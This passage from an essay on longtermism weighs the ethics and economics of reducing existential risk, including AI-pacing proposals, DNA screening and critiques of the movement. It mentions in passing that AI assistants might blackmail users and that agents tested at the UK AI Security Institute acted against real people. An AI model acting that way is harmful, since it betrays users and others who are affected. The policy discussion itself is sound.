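The examples so far involve prizes that are very unlikely whatever anyone does. Existential risk may be different. If humanity has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, survival and catastrophe are both realistic possibilities, and a donor changes their probabilities by a tiny amount. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, compares this to voting. Your candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning whether or not you vote, and your vote raises that chance very slightly.

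Ignoring small probabilities makes no difference in such cases. Someone who ignores the best and worst 0.01 per cent of outcomes still has to take a 5 per cent risk into account, and has a reason to reduce it a little.

A critic could go further and ignore small changes in probability as well. Tarsney shows that this leads to circular choices. Suppose someone will draw one of a million numbered balls, and you will get 1,000,001 extra minutes of life whichever comes up. I offer you a trade that adds one minute whatever happens but takes away 1,000,001 minutes if ball number 1 comes up. If you ignore one-in-a-million changes in probability, you accept, and you accept the same trade for every other ball. Whichever ball comes up, you have then gained 1,000,000 minutes and lost 1,000,001, so you are certain to get one minute less than you started with.

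Tarsney thinks it may be reasonable to have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a tiny change in the odds, and to choose either as long as one's choices don't form a cycle. He therefore doesn't conclude that everyone must be fanatical.

For governments, the probabilities are not especially small. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and people routinely wear seat belts and helmets to guard against smaller risks. A $10,000 donation would lower it by only one in ten billion. But if a million donors each gave that much, and the later money did as much good as the first, together they would lower the risk by one in 10,000. None of that reduction would happen if every donor decided not to give because their own effect was so small.

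Cooperation can't do the same for the improbable futures in Tarsney's first paper. The chance that humanity will fill the galaxy with digital minds hardly changes, however many people contribute. A donor could reasonably leave such futures out of the calculation and still count a large present risk.

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that donor might not need them. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, cutting its probability by one in ten billion saves an expected 0.8 lives among the eight billion people alive today, while $10,000 spent on bed nets saves 2.5. Prevention would do more good if present and future people totalled more than 25 billion, which would take less than two more centuries at 11 billion people a century. But if the donation reduced the risk by only a thousandth as much, the total would have to exceed 25 trillion, which would require humanity to last more than 200,000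 years.

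## What present responsibility asks, and of whom

Even if preventing an existential catastrophe does more good than anything else, that alone doesn't oblige anyone to work on it. Giving a kidney to a stranger also does a great deal of good, but most people consider it generous rather than required. Strict utilitarians reject this distinction because they think everyone should always do whatever is best. Other moral theories leave room for personal goals, promises and rights, so longtermists need a further argument to persuade people who hold those theories.

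### From value to duty

Greaves and MacAskill offer an argument with two premises.

1. If the stakes are very high, the personal cost is fairly small and no serious moral rule stands in the way, people ought to choose an option that does close to the most good.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all these conditions.

If both premises are true, people ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. On Greaves and MacAskill's account of value, that means one that is near-best for the far future.

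The first premise relies on the common belief that morality asks more of people in an emergency. In wartime, for instance, many people accept that they may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. The premise still allows some absolute limits. Parents might always be permitted to save their own child, and torture might always be wrong.

The second premise is most plausible for people in rich countries who are choosing a career, or choosing where to donate after deciding how much to give. It is harder to defend when the question is how much to give in total, or how much a government should spend on the future instead of on its present citizens.

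Enormous stakes raise the question of whether atrocities could be justified. Greaves and MacAskill think the guillotine would not have been justified even if the French Revolution led to a freer and more democratic world, because rules against such acts are close to absolute and there is nearly always another way to achieve a similar good. The first reason is more important, since people who commit atrocities for a better future usually believe there is no other way.

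### Individual claims and special ties

Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to many people can together outweigh one person's serious claim. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers each living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by at most one in 100,000. If a bed net costs $5 and protects two people, the same money would protect 400 million people and save 250,000 of them, lowering each protected person's chance of death by one in 1,600. Someone who compares claims one person at a time would therefore buy the nets.

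Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also have excused a Briton who chose not to fight in the Second World War, since one soldier made only a tiny difference to any other person's safety. They acknowledge a reviewer's point that the comparison is weak in one respect, because the Briton was not turning away from identifiable people he could have saved. But a donor who chooses AI safety over bed nets isn't doing that either, because nobody knows which children the nets would save. The objection applies better to a hospital that stops treating patients to pay for research on future risks.

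A different objection, based on the non-identity problem, is that we can't owe anything to people whose existence depends on what we do. Greaves and MacAskill answer that this objection would also undermine governments' duty to limit climate change, since most of the expected harm will fall on people not yet born.

People also owe more to their families, friends and fellow citizens than to strangers. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), Mogensen considers whether a generation might likewise be entitled to care more about its children than about remote descendants. If concern fell by a tenth with each generation, all future generations equal in size to ours would together count for at most nine times as much as the present one, however long humanity lasted. We would still have a strong reason to prevent extinction, but not the astronomical numbers that make prevention outweigh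 everything else.

People alive today may also have claims of justice. The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries help cause poverty by imposing unfair international rules. If he is right, some of the money that longtermists want to redirect is closer to a debt than a gift, and a debtor can't cancel a debt by giving the money to a better cause. This would limit what rich countries may take from aid budgets, but they could still pay for prevention in other ways, which would also help protect the people they owe from extinction.

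### How much to spend

Greaves and MacAskill leave open how much sacrifice morality can demand. They think that even if there is an upper limit, rich societies and most people in them are nowhere near it.

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of longtermism with very different demands. According to minimal longtermism, philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources towards a few technological risks. This might require less than 2 per cent of world GDP. According to expansive longtermism, there are many ways to improve the far future, and they matter in nearly every decision. On this view, that would remain true for decades even if more than 50 per cent of world GDP went to such work.

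On the expansive view, even your choice of breakfast could matter mainly for its effect on the far future. A nutritious breakfast might help you work better and slightly raise economic growth, while an expensive one leaves you with less to save. Greaves and Tarsney find this kind of argument suggestive but inconclusive, and they think the standard argument supports only the minimal version of longtermism.

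Greaves and Tarsney use a model to show how widely the ideal share could vary. In it, money goes either to consumption or to reducing existential risk. For each use, every doubling of spending adds a fixed amount of value, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. They assume the world now spends 0.001 per cent of its GDP on reducing existential risk, about $1 billion a year. The best share depends on how much more good an extra dollar does when spent on reducing that risk than as income for someone in extreme poverty. Greaves and Tarsney calculate the first and last rows of this table, and the same method gives the other two.

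| Value of an extra dollar on existential risk, compared with giving it to someone in extreme poverty | Best share of world GDP for reducing existential risk | Consumption left per person each year, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25% | $12,470 |
| 100 times | 2.4% | $12,200 |
| 1,000 times | 20% | $10,000 |
| 10,000 times | 71% | $3,570 |

In the first row, sharing 4 per cent of world GDP equally would give everyone about $500 a year, roughly what people in extreme poverty live on. If spending on existential risk is worth ten times as much as extra income at that level, it would have to grow tenfold, to 0.01 per cent of GDP, before the two were equally valuable. The best division of the whole economy keeps this ratio of 4 to 0.01, or 400 to 1, so about 0.25 per cent goes to existential risk.

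Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists would put the advantage at 10 times or less and others at 10,000 times or more, so the model can't settle which version is right. The evidence that returns diminish in this way is also far from conclusive. A large budget doesn't require expansive longtermism either, since Jones reached an average of 8.1 per cent of GDP for AI safety while giving future generations no weight.

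Even if 71 per cent were the best share, people might not be obliged to contribute that much. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a society where most people work on asteroid defence, AI safety or counterterrorism, live on rice and beans, and have little healthcare or entertainment. They doubt that real people would put up with this for long. They think it more likely that the best specialised projects would soon run out, and that further progress would come from good government, education and prosperity, which people want anyway. But someone who rejects extreme demands still has reason to do something. Most people who think they needn't give 99 per cent of their income to the poor don't conclude that they have no duty to help.

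### Why safety gets too little money

In the Australian Treasury lecture, economist and government minister Andrew Leigh gives several reasons why societies would spend too little on survival even if they knew the danger was real. Future people have the most to lose but can't vote, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay us to protect them.

Countries can also benefit from protection that others pay for. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and brings the world $100 billion in benefits. A country that receives 5 per cent of the benefits gains $5 billion, so it would lose $5 billion if it paid for the measure alone. Every country of that size could refuse for the same reason, even though the world would gain ten times the cost.

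Companies have a similar problem. A developer keeps much of the profit from a more capable AI system, while the benefits of safety research spread to its rivals and the public. Leigh thinks this produces too much innovation in dangerous capabilities and too little in defence. AI companies have some commercial reasons to make their products safe, since few customers want an assistant that might blackmail them. Those reasons are much weaker for an existential catastrophe, which might leave no one alive to sue the company.

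Uncertainty makes it harder to decide how much to spend. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, so insurers and fire services can plan, but extinction has no such record. Leigh worries that official estimates may be too low. They could just as easily be too high, though he is right that people can't learn from an extinction and try again.

Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters, because successful prevention looks as if nothing happened. Outbreaks of SARS, MERS, Ebola and Zika had shown what a new disease could do, but many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests when COVID-19 arrived.

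In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner argue that fear of extinction may discourage prevention by making people less patient. Their model includes a case where the population is stable and people care about their descendants. If these people's estimate of the yearly risk of extinction rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the value they place on a benefit 50 years away falls from 95 to 61 per cent of what the same benefit would be worth today. They could then invest less in the long term, which could increase the risk further.

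Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe a measure will lower the risk, they can approve it and become more hopeful about the future at the same time. The exception is large because nobody has reason to pay for a measure they expect to fail. They derived this result mathematically and did not test it on real people. It is most useful as a warning to campaigners who alarm people without giving them anything credible to support.

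### Testing AI and reporting its failures

An AI company knows more about its models than anyone else, and it has the most to gain from releasing them. Independent experts who test the models may find dangers that the company missed or played down. Outside testing works best if the testers can see what they need to and publish what they find, which METR could only partly do after its assessment of Anthropic.

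Incident reporting helps companies learn from one another's failures. Airlines report near misses so that others can correct the same fault before it causes a crash. AI developers could likewise report cases such as the one in which agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute acted against real people. The AI safety law that California passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Reporting won't help prevent a disaster that happens without smaller failures first, and experts disagree about whether smaller failures would come first.

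### Proposals to slow AI development

Safeguards take time to develop, and in 2026 several groups proposed ways to gain that time. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It originally had 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171.

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They said competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, also wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

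Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation:

- Developers of the most advanced AI would have to assess the risks of their models.
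- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A company that built a much stronger model would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.
- The government could block training that it considered too dangerous.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic.

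The waiting period is only 60 to 90 days. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so the wait would last between half and four-fifths of a doubling. That might allow a thorough round of testing, but not years of alignment research. As Gan's scenarios showed, a delay is useful only if people use it to make AI safer.

International agreement is at an earlier stage. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the free-rider problem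 remains.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but doubts that the industry should police itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company can benefit from rules that slow its competitors. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

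A rule can be good even if a company stands to gain from it, but the company's interest is a reason to examine the details. Audits of only the most capable models would mostly burden leading companies such as Anthropic, while an expensive licence required of every developer would protect those companies from smaller rivals. It also matters whether regulators have enough expertise of their own to reject a company's account of its models.

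Other critics think the plan is too optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no developer, however careful, yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If they are right, testing and short delays would not be enough, and the responsible choice would be not to build one.

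### Screening, restraint and preparation in biology

Biological safeguards have wider support. The most developed is DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from the US government's health preparedness agency, sets out earlier guidance that recommended these checks and asked companies to keep records.

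The White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report concerning orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers laboratory machines that make DNA. A federal standards agency will test the screening systems, and institutions that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

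The federal screening requirement binds only people and organisations that accept federal research money, and a future president could change it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier. Members of both parties have introduced bills in both houses.

An open letter reproduced by HEAL Security also calls for mandatory screening. Its supporters include the heads of major AI companies, AI sceptics and leading life scientists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that US rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

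Screening has to be reliable without making ordinary research slow and expensive. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to get genetic material cheaply and easily.

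Some responsibilities fall on scientists and funders, who can decide not to begin a dangerous project. Mirror life is the clearest case. The 1972 treaty bans biological weapons but allows peaceful research, so preventing the creation of mirror bacteria depends largely on researchers refusing to make them and funders refusing to pay for attempts. Scientists can also ask for an outside review before they start risky work, when it is still easy to stop.

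Governments have to prepare for outbreaks they fail to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the US system is structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose combining prevention with disease monitoring, better ways to trace an attack to its source, and a faster response. A government has less reason to use a biological weapon if its target can contain the disease and identify the attacker. Deterrence wouldn't prevent laboratory accidents or attacks by people who expect to die, but the same preparations would still limit the damage.

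Leigh points out that an engineered pathogen may not resemble any natural one, so it makes sense to invest in general defences, including monitoring that can detect an unfamiliar disease, diagnostic tests that are quick to develop, and vaccine methods that scientists can adapt to a new threat. Unlike many precautions against AI takeover, these defences would save lives even if no existential threat ever appeared.

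### What the safeguards would cost

Slowing AI could delay new medicines. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about six million more deaths, equal to 0.075 per cent of the people alive today. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.075 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate of the risk from AI, but less than a hundredth of Ord's 10 per cent estimate. A 90-day delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.02 points.

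Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for a utilitarian who counts future people, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space colonization by more than ten million years. Few people would accept this conclusion, so a case for slowing AI is more likely to persuade them if it also holds when only people alive today are counted.

Safeguards can also concentrate power. A government that can block a training run could use that authority to punish a company that criticises it, or to keep the best AI for its own army. Court review, published reasons for each decision, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them would reduce this danger, though they would also slow decisions.

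The loss of privacy depends on the measure. Sewage testing can reveal that a disease is spreading in a city without identifying anyone who has it, whereas DNA suppliers have to record who their customers are. To enforce limits on AI training, governments would mainly need to know about large data centres and what companies do in them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes constant monitoring of everyone as a possible defence if individuals could easily destroy civilisation. None of the 2026 proposals comes close to this, but his example shows how far a government might go if it believed the stakes justified almost anything.

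### Whether longtermism neglects present injustice

The philosopher Émile Torres fears that longtermism encourages people to treat even terrible suffering as unimportant. In *Against longtermism* (2021), Torres points to Bostrom's description of the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". A longtermist who gives little weight to losses that aren't permanent could see climate change as secondary even if it killed millions of poor people.

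Torres also cites Beckstead's claim that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries tend to have more influence on the future. Torres sees this as a way for privileged people to justify favouring themselves.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, makes a related argument in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). She says wealthy people worried about a future superintelligence have funded the companies racing to build one, while existing systems continue to cause harm. For example, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

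Gebru and Torres developed the case together in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which traces longtermism and several related movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argues that the same wish to perfect humanity drives the effort to build AGI. In their view, nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. They want engineers to build AI for specific, well-defined tasks, and to protect the people whom existing systems already exploit or discriminate against.

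Longtermists can reply that a pandemic or an AI catastrophe would also kill the world's poorest people, who usually have the least protection. Beckstead's claim leaves out the cost of saving a life, which is generally far lower in poor countries. A movement's origins don't show that its arguments are false, but they are a good reason to check whether its members still hold its founders' prejudices.

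Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not distract the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time or how donors spend their money, which are both more limited than public concern.

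Gebru's point about funding is harder to answer, because money intended to make AI safer helped build a leading company in the race. But some remedies would address both sides' concerns. Outside testers can look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, and building the narrow, testable systems that Gebru and Torres prefer would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

### Who speaks for humanity

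Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who were studying existential risk, made a different objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that a small, unrepresentative group was deciding for everyone what counts as a catastrophe and which risks are acceptable. Much of the field had adopted what they called a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism with the hope that technology will transform humanity and spread it through space. Most people do not share these views.

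This affects the definition of existential risk. On Ord's account, a civilisation that permanently gave up technological progress would suffer an existential catastrophe even if its people were happy with their choice. Someone who values a modest, stable way of life could reasonably object to calling that a disaster comparable to extinction.

Cremer and Kemp also worried that the remedies could create new dangers. If experts convince a government that humanity's survival is at stake, it may respond with secrecy and emergency powers. They recommended studying the causes of extinction separately from what an ideal future would be, involving the public in decisions about risk, and finding more varied sources of funding. They reported that senior scholars had told them privately that researchers who criticised leading figures could lose their funding.

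Defenders answer that people don't need to agree on an ideal future to want to avoid extinction. A Buddhist monk, a trade unionist and a transhumanist all have reasons to support better vaccines. A popular decision can also be unjust to people who have no vote, including foreigners and future generations.

These replies work much better for preventing extinction than for choosing what humanity does if it survives. Decisions about who controls superintelligent AI, what rights digital minds should have, or who may claim other planets could affect everyone for a very long time, and reasonable people disagree about all of them. MacAskill's concern about lock-in supports Cremer and Kemp on this point, since a small group could make its own mistakes permanent.

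Governments have tried a few ways of including people who would otherwise have no voice. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. Several countries have used citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and advise the government. An assembly usually takes months to reach conclusions, longer than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan.
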